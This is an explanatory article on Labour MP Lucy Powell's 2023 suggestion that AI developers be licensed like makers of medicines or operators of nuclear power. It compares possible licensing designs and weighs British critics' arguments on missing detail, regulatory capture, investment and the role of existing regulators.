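# Lucy Powell's 2023 proposal to license AI developers, its British critics and Labour's later plans

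## What Lucy Powell proposed in June 2023

In June 2023 Lucy Powell, digital policy spokesperson for Britain's opposition Labour Party, said that companies should need a licence from a public authority before building the kind of AI model that powers ChatGPT. She pointed to medicines and nuclear power as industries that already work this way. She made the suggestion in a newspaper interview rather than a policy document, and left out most of the detail that a working scheme would need.

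### Background

Powell, the MP for Manchester Central, was shadow secretary of state for digital, culture, media and sport. Shadow ministers speak for the opposition in a given field and question the corresponding minister, but they hold no government office. Powell's brief still covered AI, although the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had moved technology policy into a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology earlier in 2023. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, did not rearrange the shadow cabinet to match until September.

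The subject had become urgent because of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Morrison (2023), in *Keir Starmer wants to “speed up” pace of AI regulation*, described it as one of the fastest-growing products in history. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI model that learns from vast amounts of text to process and produce language. Large language models are one type of foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which companies can build many products. For example, a bank's customer-service tool and a program that summarises medical notes may both use the same foundation model.

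On 29 March 2023 the UK Government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators instead of creating a new one. Each regulator would apply five principles in its own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and seek redress. The principles would have no statutory force at first. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to them later, but said they would drop that plan if the system worked without it.

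The government's approach was to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which is hard to do with a model that has thousands of uses. Ministers acknowledged this difficulty, writing that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within the remit of any single regulator and that a defect in a foundation model could quickly spread to every product adapted from it. But they called specific regulatory action on such models "premature", saying it risked stifling innovation and slowing the adoption of AI.

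By late May the government's tone had changed, though its policy had not. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The statement acknowledged that such threats were worth discussing but did not predict them. It also defended the white paper as a deliberately "agile" response.

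### The Guardian interview

Powell gave the interview to the Guardian on 5 June, the day before the technology industry's trade body, techUK, held a policy conference (*Tech Policy Leadership Conference 2023*, 2023). In the United States, Fox News quoted the interview at some length that week.

Fox News quoted Powell criticising "the lack of any regulation of the large language models" that companies can then apply across a range of tools. She wanted rules on "how they are built, how they are managed or how they are controlled". Ministers had admitted this gap in the white paper. If no existing regulator is responsible for the underlying model, asking existing regulators to cover AI leaves the model unregulated.

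Powell cited medicines and nuclear power and said "that is the kind of model we should be thinking about", one in which a company must hold a licence "in order to build these models". She called the two industries "good examples of how this can be done". Her phrasing was tentative. She offered the industries as places to look for a design and did not say that Labour had one.

The interview is also the usual source for the idea that an arm's-length body, a public agency that works at some distance from ministers, would run the scheme. The Spectator's Isabel Hardman attributed the idea to Powell in *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck*, but paraphrased her. Fox News mentioned public regulators only in its own description of how Britain governs medicines and nuclear power. The arm's-length body may have been part of Powell's proposal, or it may only have been implied by the comparisons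 with medicines and nuclear power.

Powell argued that requiring licences would make developers more open about their training data, the material from which a model learns, according to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site that summarised the interview. Later in June, she complained to Tech Monitor, a trade publication, that there was "no accountability or auditing or understanding of how those models are built", or of whose data had gone into them. She said a regulator that examined models before release could catch copyright violations and algorithmic discrimination. She said she raised the idea because it had "not been part of the policy debate".

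She also contrasted licensing with outright bans. Fox News reported her view that government should regulate how the technology develops and should not prohibit particular technologies, as the European Union was seeking to do with some uses of facial recognition in its AI Act, then a draft. A licensing rule also forbids an activity to anyone without a licence, but Powell was rejecting a list of forbidden uses. However, Tech Monitor noted that she did not rule out regulating or banning particular applications, though she declined to endorse the European approach. She had told the Commons in March that Britain should be first to set the rules, partly because businesses want certainty, and she told Politico that regulation should not be a means to "stop the world happening".

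Finally, Powell made a general argument about the role of the state, saying that the speed of AI's development called for "an active, interventionist government approach" and not a hands-off one. That argument would support a licence, but it would equally support compulsory testing or a duty to report to government, without requiring prior permission.

Reporters restated the proposal in ways that moved the point at which a company would need permission.

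| Account | What would need a licence or approval |
| --- | --- |
| Powell's words, as quoted by Fox News | Building large language models |
| Fox News, in its own summary | Working on advanced AI tools |
| Hardman | Working on advanced AI |
| Tech Monitor | Foundation models, with scrutiny before release |
| CoinGeek | Large language model platforms, before they operate in the country |

These differences would matter a good deal in law. A company would need a licence to build before it started training a model. Scrutiny before release comes after the model exists and is closer to product authorisation, the approval of a particular product before it goes on sale. A licence to operate in Britain would cover an American company that trains its models in America, which a British licence to build might not. Powell added to the confusion by speaking of building in one interview and of checks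 before release in another. The label "advanced AI", however, came from the reporters. Fox News also attributed the proposal to the Labour Party as a whole, which went further than the quotations.

### The harms Powell had in mind

Powell told the Guardian that the technology's "unintended consequences" included "bias, discrimination, surveillance". She had explained these concerns in the Commons that spring, in speeches collected in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*. Facial recognition trained mostly on white faces is more likely to misidentify a black face, she said, and chatbots reproduce the limits of their creators and their data. Employers were using algorithms to allot holidays, assign roles and rate performance, and a low rating could lead to dismissal. Workers who do not know that an algorithm is rating them cannot challenge it. Powell treated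 the loss of privacy as a harm in itself, whatever the employer did with the data.

Powell was also concerned about jobs. Fox News reported that she believed AI could disrupt the British economy as drastically as the deindustrialisation of the 1970s and 1980s, when many towns lost the factories and mines that had employed their residents. She told Tech Monitor that she thought the most exposed jobs were lower-paid ones in distribution, processing and call centres, which were often the jobs that had come into former industrial areas after those losses. She left open whether the disruption would affect a few sectors or the whole economy.

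In the remarks that Fox News quoted, Powell worried about AI treating people unfairly, watching them or replacing them, and some of that was already happening. These worries are different from extinction risk, the possibility that AI could kill most or all of humanity, but the two subjects were easy to confuse that week. On the day of Powell's interview, Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", and spoke of cyber and biological weapons and of systems that people could not control. Fox News put both sets of remarks in one article. The comparison with nuclear power also brings catastrophe to mind.

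A licence to build models suits some of those worries better than others. If a model learns prejudice from its training data, every product built on it may inherit the fault, so it makes sense to inspect the model. Surveillance at work, by contrast, depends mostly on what an employer chooses to do, often with software much simpler than a large language model. Licensing is least suited to preventing job losses, because a model could pass every safety test and still replace the workers in a call centre. Powell's case for licensing was strongest on bias and the use of other people's data. For the rest, she would have needed other laws, especially on employment.

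### The World at One and the July speech

On 6 June Powell defended the idea on the World at One, BBC Radio 4's lunchtime news programme. The date comes from the timestamp on The Spectator Australia's copy of Hardman's account, *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023), which is in the early hours of 7 June in Australia, when it was still the afternoon of 6 June in London.

The presenter, Sarah Montague, asked why Labour had said so little about AI before, and whether the government was already doing what Powell wanted. Powell replied that Sunak was coming to the subject "quite late in the day". Montague then asked how the regulatory framework might work. "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework," Powell said. She said she would "very, very quickly" bring together a group of people to work with the government and "draw up some of those guard rails", and again mentioned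 nuclear power and the licensing of medicines as similar models. Asked whether she had used ChatGPT or Google's rival Bard, she said she had tried "it" out, it would not write jokes about the Conservative Party, and her teenagers had used it for homework without success. Hardman thought Powell performed poorly.

The candid admission changed Powell's proposal. On 5 June she had described a licence. A day later, the first step was a working group that might study licensing, among other things.

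Powell's emphasis shifted again in July, when she addressed technology leaders on AI and work. According to Tech Monitor, which had an advance copy of the speech, she called the government's approach "confused, chaotic and slow" and said its AI strategy had been "out of date almost as soon as it was published". Powell argued that workers could gain from technology or could end up "on the wrong side of biased algorithms and robot firing". She promised that Labour would ensure that technologies for monitoring, hiring and dismissing staff were designed with workers' safety in mind, and she described a new body, Skills England, to improve training. The report doesn't mention licences, only Labour's earlier call for a single body to regulate the *use* of AI, which is not what Powell had told the Guardian.

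### A spokesperson's suggestion

Labour did not adopt licensing as party policy while Powell held the digital brief. Tech Monitor reported in June that party insiders were accusing her of "freelancing" on AI. A Labour green paper on digital policy, promised for May, had not been published, and Powell said it would be out by the end of the summer. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, told the magazine that both main parties' interventions on AI were "probably more signals of intent" than finished proposals.

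Starmer did not settle the matter either. He said on 13 June that foundation AI "needs regulation", but the suggestion that this might include a licensing regime was in Morrison's words, not his. According to the transcript on Streetguide, Powell asked the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, in the Commons the next day whether the white paper was "now defunct", and did not mention licences in that exchange.

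The clearest evidence is Dawood's *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?*, which reported in November that the party had still not laid out a full position on regulation. It described licensing as something that Powell, by then the former shadow digital secretary, had "suggested". An industry source told Dawood that Labour frontbenchers had discussed licensing, so the idea went beyond one interview. But Peter Kyle, who had taken over technology policy in September, was by then promising reporting and safety-testing requirements for the most advanced models instead.

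### What the proposal left open

Powell never said which models would need a licence, or proposed a measure for deciding. Her phrase "these models" referred to large language models, which include a university's small experimental system as well as the one behind ChatGPT. Dawood's industry source warned that any scheme would need tiers to avoid disadvantaging smaller businesses, and tiers require a threshold. In the white paper, ministers had already suggested one possible measure, the computing power used to train a model, which they thought was easier to assess than data or talent. They were considering it for a duty to report models over a certain size rather than a duty to seek permission.

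The test for applicants was equally unclear. Her remarks suggest that an examiner would look at the origin of the training data and at signs of discrimination, but they do not indicate how much bias would be too much, or whether a company could meet the standard before its model existed. Ministers had noted in the white paper that researchers did not agree on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do, so an inspector in 2023 would have had little settled science to apply.

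The accounts vary on who would do the inspecting, mentioning an arm's-length body, a new regulator and, as a first step, a group to draw up guard rails. By November Labour had still not decided whether the job should go to a new regulator or to an existing body with wider powers, perhaps the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Powell did not name a penalty in these interviews for building a model without a licence, or explain what would happen to models companies had already released.

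## What a licence to build AI models would require

A licence is permission that a person or company must get from a public authority before starting an activity. Anyone who starts without one breaks the law, even if no harm follows. The applicant has to persuade the authority, which does not have to prove that the activity is dangerous. A licensing requirement for building AI models would therefore make it unlawful to train a model until a regulator had agreed.

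A licence differs from three similar legal instruments. Product authorisation covers a single product, not the company that makes it. Registration requires a person or company to tell an authority about an activity, but not to wait for permission. For example, manufacturers must notify the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before they supply an e-cigarette containing nicotine, but the MHRA (2023) says it does not approve these products. Binding requirements are legal duties, such as testing or reporting, which a regulator can enforce with fines after a breach. A licence usually has duties like these among its conditions, but Parliament can impose them without a licence.

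People often use these terms loosely. Even the MHRA calls its approval of a medicine a "licence", so when Powell cited the licensing of medicines, she could have meant permission to manufacture drugs or approval of each drug. The licensing of nuclear power, her other example, differs from both.

### Medicines

A company that makes, assembles or imports medicines for people needs a manufacturer's licence, according to the MHRA's *Apply for manufacturer or wholesaler of medicines licences*. The company submits details of its site and responsible staff, and an inspector checks that it follows good manufacturing practice, a set of standards for production and quality. The MHRA grants the licence once the company has dealt with any faults the inspector reports. An application should take 90 working days. The licence shows that the company can make medicines properly, not that a given drug works.

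The company also needs a marketing authorisation, a form of product authorisation, for each medicine. For a new drug, it must supply pharmaceutical, non-clinical and clinical data showing that the benefits outweigh the risks "in the indications claimed for", meaning the conditions the medicine is meant to treat (MHRA, *Types of application for marketing authorisations (legal basis of applications)*). The MHRA therefore judges a drug for named uses and does not have to consider everything a patient might try it for.

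The MHRA's *National assessment procedure for medicines* sets out the timetable. For an innovative medicine, assessors have 90 days to examine the evidence and send the company their questions. The company has six months to reply, and that time doesn't count towards the MHRA's deadlines. The MHRA can approve the drug by day 150 if the answers resolve all its concerns. Otherwise, it decides by day 210. It refuses a drug on the merits only after advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, an expert advisory body, and the company can argue its case to the commission first. Approvals have an expiry date and may carry conditions.

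Before a medicine goes on sale in Britain, the MHRA must approve its clinical trials, and companies that make experimental medicines for those trials need a manufacturer's licence. Once the medicine is on sale, the agency monitors reports of side effects. It can suspend a manufacturer's licence over a safety problem or while it investigates, and sometimes revokes one permanently, according to the MHRA's *Suspended and revoked licences and registrations for manufacturers and wholesalers of medicines* (2014). Selling a medicine that lacks the necessary authorisation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

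### Nuclear power

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may use a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issues these licences in Great Britain and describes the process in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). The applicant must be a corporate body, which ONR presumes will be based in the UK, and must control safety on the site even if it has a parent company. It also needs a secure right to occupy the land. For a power station, that may mean several hundred years, because the operator must dismantle the plant and clean up afterwards.

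The applicant submits a dossier covering the site, the installation, its staff, and its plans for emergencies, waste and decommissioning. The dossier also includes a safety case, a documented argument that the installation can be built and run safely, which the applicant develops as the project advances. ONR may ask the applicant to work for a period as if it already held the licence, to test its management arrangements. The Chief Nuclear Inspector decides whether to grant the licence after ONR has consulted the environmental regulator. A rejected applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask for a review of the process or seek judicial review.

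Even a site licence "is not itself permission to start nuclear-related construction", according to ONR's *Licensing of new reactors*. ONR sets hold points, stages at which work must stop until ONR consents. These typically come before the company pours the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, before it brings in fuel, and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction.

A nuclear site licence lasts indefinitely, and the holder cannot transfer it. It normally has 36 standard conditions, on subjects from staff training to radioactive waste. Most of them set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it. ONR can change the conditions at any time. If an operator falls short, ONR's powers range from giving advice to starting court proceedings, according to its *Enforcement*. Directors can also face prosecution if their neglect leads to a health and safety offence.

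### What would need permission

Applied to AI, the two regimes suggest three things that a regulator could license or approve.

| What needs permission | Closest precedent | When | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Manufacturer's licence | Before it trains any model the law covers | Security, staff and safety procedures |
| Each large training run | Nuclear hold point | Before the run, and perhaps partway through | The company's plans and its forecast of what the model will be able to do |
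| The finished model | Marketing authorisation | Before release | Tests of the model |

Powell's remarks together could support any of the three. The choice matters because a regulator cannot test a model before it exists.

A month after her Guardian interview, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed these choices in detail. The paper examined how governments could control highly capable foundation models that might threaten public safety. It called these models frontier AI, a term that more often means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics.

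They presented licensing as the strictest of several options. A government could instead set binding safety standards and penalise companies that broke them, but penalties come after the breach. They thought a licence would be justified only for the highest-risk AI, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers excessively. On that view, the model behind ChatGPT should not have needed a licence when Powell made her proposal.

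Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to release a model widely from a licence to develop it. To get a release licence, a developer would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards, much as in drug approval. They feared that a release licence might come too late for very dangerous models, because someone could steal a model before its release, developers often use new models internally or test them on a small scale first, and some models might never be meant for release.

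A development licence could therefore require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. A company can show that it meets these requirements before the model exists, and they are close to what ONR asks of a nuclear operator. Training can take several months, and developers commonly save copies of the model during that time. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that companies might have to test these copies, which would give a regulator something like a nuclear hold point.

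A developer would also need to know in advance whether the law covered its model. The paper suggested one possible threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in a training run. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. But as methods improve, the same amount of computing produces better models, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly dangerous models. The paper suggested that the threshold could fall over time.

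The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, looked instead at what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. *Safe before sale* (2023), its paper based on 20 expert interviews and a literature review, found foundation models at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of devices, and more novel. It recommended requiring regulators' approval before a foundation model goes on the market, with compulsory outside audits and the burden of proof on the developer. Some high-risk uses would need further approval.

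For training, however, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked only that developers notify regulators before large training runs and share information about them. A company would have to register but could start building a model without permission, and would need authorisation later for the product. The scheme would still be expensive to run. The institute wanted an AI regulator to have funding comparable to that of regulators in fields such as nuclear power, and put the Office for Nuclear Regulation's revenue at about £90 million and its staff at around 700.

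### Where the comparisons hold and where they fail

Both comparisons are partly apt. A developer knows far more about its model than any outsider, as a drug company does about its drug, which is a good reason to make the developer supply the evidence. The most advanced training runs, like reactors, cost so much that a regulator would have only a few developers to watch. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that this would change if millions of people could afford to train such models.

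The biggest difficulty would be deciding what test a model must pass. A drug trial measures defined outcomes in patients with a particular condition, but AI had no equivalent in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Testers relied largely on improvised methods such as red-teaming, in which they try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. An Ada Lovelace Institute study, covered in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, found that evaluations alone could not establish that products built on foundation models were safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also has to use judgement when it assesses a safety case, but Britain has licensed reactors since the early 1960s. An AI regulator would have had no such experience, and a company refused a licence would have had no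 agreed standard by which to challenge the decision.

The range of uses is a further problem. The MHRA approves a drug for named conditions, while a foundation model may end up in thousands of products that its developer never planned. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, concluded that FDA-style approval works best for a finished application. Identifying every harm from the underlying model in advance might be intractable, according to its *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts, but still wanted approval of the model itself because risks spread from it.

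These positions are easier to reconcile if the regulator checks only for a short list of dangers, such as whether a model would help a non-expert make a biological weapon. It cannot certify that a general-purpose model is safe for every use. Bias was Powell's best argument for inspecting models, but it is harder to check this way because the same prejudice could do serious harm in a recruitment tool and almost none in a program that corrects computer code.

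The nuclear comparison fails in one respect, because a reactor stays where it was built and a model is a file that people can copy. A reactor's operator remains responsible until the site is no longer dangerous. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, cannot get the copies back, so the model would stay in use even if a regulator revoked the developer's licence. Revocation would have much more effect on a service like ChatGPT, which runs on computers that the developer controls.

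### Three test cases

Three hypothetical developers show how much depends on the design. The answers below are original analysis, not anyone's stated policy.

| Design | US company that trains abroad and sells access in Britain | British start-up that adapts an open-weight model | British university that trains a small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence to build any language model in Britain | Not covered | Covered if adapting counts as building | Covered |
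| Licence for training runs in Britain above 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Almost never covered | Not covered |
| Approval before anyone supplies a foundation model in Britain | Covered | Covered if the adapted version counts as a new model | Covered only on release |
| Advance notice of large training runs in Britain | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

American companies are the most important case, because OpenAI is one of them and a law that licensed only building in Britain would miss it. Nuclear licensing is little help here, since a site licence covers a particular piece of land in Great Britain. Medicines law is a more useful model. Importers need a licence, and the MHRA also inspects overseas factories, according to its *Good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*. Britain could similarly require an inspection of a company's American training operation before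 letting it sell access in Britain, provided the company thought the British market worth the trouble. Anderljung and colleagues also favoured rules on which models people in a country can use, because developers can move abroad more easily than their customers can.

A start-up that adapts an existing model is the hardest case. Adapting a model normally takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it, so a threshold applied to each training run would not cover the start-up. Suppose the original developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the start-up added 2 × 10²⁵, an unusually large amount for an adaptation. Neither run would reach a threshold of 10²⁶, but their total would exceed it. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested some minimal requirements for releasing open models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. The original developer would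 have to meet those requirements, but it might be abroad and sell nothing in Britain.

Product authorisation would cover the start-up, but the start-up might have no access to the original training data and so be unable to answer questions about it. Medicines law offers a partial solution. The maker of a generic drug can leave out clinical trials if it shows that its product is equivalent to one already authorised, and the MHRA asks for extra data when a product differs in strength or intended use. An AI regulator could likewise ask the start-up to test only what it had changed. But this would work only if the regulator had already approved the original model, and even a small adaptation can remove a model's safeguards.

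Powell's words, read literally, would require the university to get permission to build even a small language model. Her examples support that reading, since research reactors need a site licence and makers of experimental medicines need a manufacturer's licence. ONR has guidance on treating smaller applicants proportionately, but they still have to apply. A computing threshold would exempt the university. Under product authorisation, it could train and study its model without approval but would need approval to release it, perhaps even for free.

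## The British criticisms and the replies to them

Much of the British criticism relevant to Powell's proposal was about AI regulation in general. Isabel Hardman of the Spectator was responding to Powell, but Stability AI, a British developer, and techUK, the trade body, were giving evidence to Parliament, mostly about the government's white paper, and one free-market think tank was responding to a speech by Rishi Sunak. The three organisations' arguments also apply to licensing, but they are not evidence of what the organisations thought of Powell's proposal.

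### Missing detail

In a Spectator article published on the day of Powell's World at One interview, Hardman criticised Labour more than the licensing proposal. Hardman wrote that the party regularly attacked policies by saying "we would do this better" without analysing the wider problem or explaining why a Labour government would be more competent, and gave Powell's answers on AI as an example. Hardman thought it perhaps unfair to single Powell out, because most MPs knew little about AI and liked to mention it in speeches to seem up to date.

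Hardman was right on the facts, since Powell had not said which models would need a licence or how a company would get one. In her defence, an opposition spokesperson has no department to draft a scheme, and the ministers she was criticising had not yet decided whether regulators would have a legal duty to apply the white paper's principles. The missing details also do not count against licensing itself, and Anderljung and colleagues published a fairly detailed design for a licensing scheme a month later.

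But the lack of a specified threshold matters more for a licence than for most proposals. Powell's scheme could have covered a handful of companies or thousands, depending on the threshold, and the other objections are hard to judge without knowing how many.

### Large developers and small ones

A developer applying for a licence would have to pay for security, testing and legal advice, and some of that cost is the same whatever the developer's size. An application costing $1 million, for example, would take half the budget of a start-up that had raised $2 million. It would equal about 1 per cent of the $100 million that OpenAI is usually estimated to have spent on GPT-4, its most capable model in 2023. A large developer might therefore welcome a licence that its smaller competitors could not afford.

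Some large developers favoured the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked American senators in May 2023 to consider licensing the most powerful models. Altman may have been sincere about the danger, but licensing would also have suited OpenAI. Critics call the general problem regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to regulate.

Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, made the case for smaller developers in September 2023, at the first hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *Large language models* (2023). Brooks supported the white paper and was not answering Powell. He said small companies no longer had to train a model from scratch, because they could download an open-weight model and adapt it. Stability AI had adapted Meta's Llama 2 within days, and people had downloaded the result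 about 300,000 times in a month. If a licence to build had covered adaptations, and the regulator had taken the 90 working days that the MHRA allows for a manufacturer's licence, the application would have taken far longer than the adaptation.

Brooks also warned against repeating the history of the internet, which had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He wanted ministers to make competition in AI an explicit policy objective. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same hearing that large technology companies had an interest in closed systems because they did not want competitors to disrupt them. He saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture".

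The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee agreed in its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), calling the risk "real and growing". It warned that companies might lobby for rules that kept competitors out, that officials who lacked technical knowledge might come to depend on a few industry experts, or that everyone involved might think alike. The committee was worried about AI policy as a whole, not Powell's proposal in particular. Its witnesses also had interests of their own. One of the strongest warnings, about a "government-protected cartel", came from Andreessen Horowitz, an American firm that invests in technology start-ups.

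A licensing authority would be especially vulnerable to regulatory capture, because it would decide who could compete and would need expert staff to check what applicants told it. The government had very few such staff in 2023. Ian Hogarth, who chaired its Frontier AI Taskforce, told the Communications and Digital Committee that he found one researcher with a machine-learning background in the technology department when he arrived. In 11 weeks he had recruited ten people with expertise in frontier AI, while private companies were offering such people ten times the pay.

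The best reply is to require licences only above a high threshold. According to figures in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report, Britain had roughly 3,170 AI companies, of which 60 per cent were micro-businesses and only a small proportion were likely to build large language models. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Anderljung and colleagues suggested, would have exempted nearly all of them. Companies above the threshold could afford a licence. Epoch, a research group, told the committee that within three years a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop. At those prices, the cost of computing is a far bigger barrier to competitors than a licence.

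Brooks's own evidence supports this reply. He expected that developers of the largest models, which might help someone make a dangerous molecule, would in future have to go through an evaluation before release. That is close to product authorisation, though only for a few models. He objected to treating every model as if it carried that risk.

A high threshold doesn't fully prevent capture. The few licence holders would know the most about the models, so officials would want their help writing the tests. A growing company that reached the threshold would then face rules its rivals had helped write. Licence conditions could also favour some kinds of developer over others. Hogarth pointed out that a closed model gives a government something like an off switch, whereas nobody can recall an open one. If a regulator insisted on being able to withdraw a model from use, no developer of open-weight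 models could comply, whatever its size.

The committee recommended that officials measure the effect of new policies on competition, publish proposed technical standards for consultation, and invite outsiders to challenge their thinking. These remedies would help a licensing body as much as any other. The government's response did not satisfy the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell. Computer Weekly reported that in May 2024 she wrote to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, about a lack of action on competition and regulatory capture.

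### Investment

Matthew Lesh, director of public policy at the Institute of Economic Affairs, warned that "precautionary overregulation" could damage investment and make Britain "an AI backwater". He was responding to Sunak's October 2023 speech on AI safety, in which the prime minister said that humanity could lose control of superintelligent AI. Lesh thought Sunak was right not to rush to regulate and objected to what he saw as fearmongering. He accepted that safety measures would be necessary "to tackle specific problems as they arise".

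A licence is precautionary in Lesh's sense, because a company would have to satisfy a regulator before it had harmed anyone. But his warning applies only if getting the licence is expensive or slow enough to affect where a company invests, and if the company can avoid it by going elsewhere. Lesh gave no evidence for either condition in his short statement.

Some evidence on the first comes from techUK, which had more reason than most to stress the cost of regulation. In July 2023 MPs asked its associate director for policy, Neil Ross, whether start-ups were choosing the European Union over Britain because of its technology rules. Ross did not accept that they were, and called regulation "a small part of that calculation", according to the transcript of the European Scrutiny Committee's *Regulating after Brexit* (2023). He said companies looked for skilled staff, infrastructure, market access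 and a good business environment, which included tax and regulation. He added that some semiconductor companies had looked for a British site for a new plant, found none that would be viable within a few years, and gone abroad, usually to Texas.

Ross later added that he had not meant to play down the role of regulation. He was also comparing existing British and European rules, neither of which let an official forbid a company from training a model. A licence might influence investors more than the rules he had in mind.

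Whether a company could avoid the licence by moving abroad depends on what it covers. Lesh's objection is strong against a licence that covers only building models in Britain, because such a licence would drive away research without protecting the public. If Britain required approval before anyone supplied a model there, a developer could not avoid the requirement by moving abroad. But it might keep its product out of Britain, which would hurt British businesses that wanted to use it.

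Some people who shared Lesh's concern about investment still supported binding rules. In *Tipping Point*, a paper from the Adam Smith Institute, another free-market think tank, Axiotes and Bolland (2023) called for a "permissive regulatory regime" and proposed to attract AI companies with lower corporation tax, easier visas and more computing power. But they also wanted compulsory outside audits of the largest or riskiest training runs, because even the engineers who build large language models do not understand their inner workings well. They recommended licences for bio-engineering but not for AI developers, though the audits would have put a legal duty on much the same companies as a licence with a high threshold. Connor Axiotes had by then left the institute for Conjecture, an AI safety company, which may help to explain the emphasis on audits.

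Others argued that regulation could attract business. Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, disagreed with Ross at the July hearing and told the European Scrutiny Committee that Britain needed credible rules at home if it wanted to lead internationally. The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, told the Communications and Digital Committee in November that safety was "a necessary precondition to innovation", since people would not adopt AI they could not trust. Powell had similarly argued that businesses wanted certainty. These are good arguments for clear rules, but a testing requirement might earn as much trust as a licence and cost less.

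The Lords report described the mistakes of regulating a new technology too strictly and of regulating it too late. An 1865 law required someone to walk in front of the new motor cars with a red flag, which soon looked absurd. Seatbelts existed from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

### Existing regulators

The white paper's supporters also objected to regulating the model itself on the grounds that the risks depend on how people use it. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gave the examples of using a language model to write poetry and using one to recommend medical treatment. A regulator that licensed the underlying model would have to consider both uses, along with thousands of others, before most of them existed.

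techUK took this view when it gave evidence alongside Ostmann on 17 October 2023. Katherine Holden, who led its work on AI, told the Communications and Digital Committee that regulation should be a matter for each sector's regulator, because regulators knew the rules in their own fields and how companies there used the technology. She was answering a question about whether Britain needed a single statutory AI regulator, not a question about licences. Holden admitted that expertise varied widely among more than 95 regulators, and asked for more funding and an independent central body to keep them consistent. But she thought that many already had sufficient powers. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office had recently issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot. Holden wanted more research before anyone gave regulators new powers in a "knee-jerk response".

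Birtwistle, who was on the same panel, agreed that regulation worked best close to the point of use. But he said many risks would "flow from decisions that are made upstream by developers", and few regulators had powers over developers. If a company built a medical device on a foundation model, the MHRA could insist that the model did not discriminate when used in the device, but could not make the developer fix the same fault for everyone else. He said some fields had no regulator at all, including recruitment and employment, where Powell had some of her strongest concerns.

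Ostmann, who broadly supported the white paper, saw a related problem. A bank that runs its customer service on a chatbot like ChatGPT has to meet the financial regulator's standards, but it may not be able to find out how the developer trained the model, so it cannot easily check whether the chatbot meets them.

Birtwistle had the stronger argument. The Snap case does not show that existing powers are enough, because the Information Commissioner can act only on data protection, and ministers had acknowledged the gap in the white paper. But Birtwistle's evidence supports Powell's complaint more than her remedy. He, Ostmann and Holden all discussed measures that would not require a developer to ask permission. Birtwistle told the committee that requirements for transparency, information sharing and evaluation should in time form the basis of a legal framework. Ostmann mentioned a proposal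 for a central register of models, with reports on their capabilities and on safety incidents, and Holden agreed with him about the importance of registries and auditing.

Licensing would also let a regulator stop a developer before any harm occurs. That power is most valuable when nobody can undo the harm, as when a company releases the weights of a dangerous model or a thief copies them. It is less necessary for a biased model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the regulator could order the developer to correct it.

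### What ministers said

On 4 July 2023, a month after Powell's interview, Sunak gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He divided the risks of AI into disruption to society and the economy, deliberate misuse, models that could act in the real world, and capabilities that nobody yet understood, which he linked to existential risk. He treated national security as a separate concern. He described his plans for an international summit as "quite early thinking", according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023). The following week, Greg Smith, a Conservative MP, told the European Scrutiny Committee that Sunak had seen no need for legislation but had accepted that it might become necessary.

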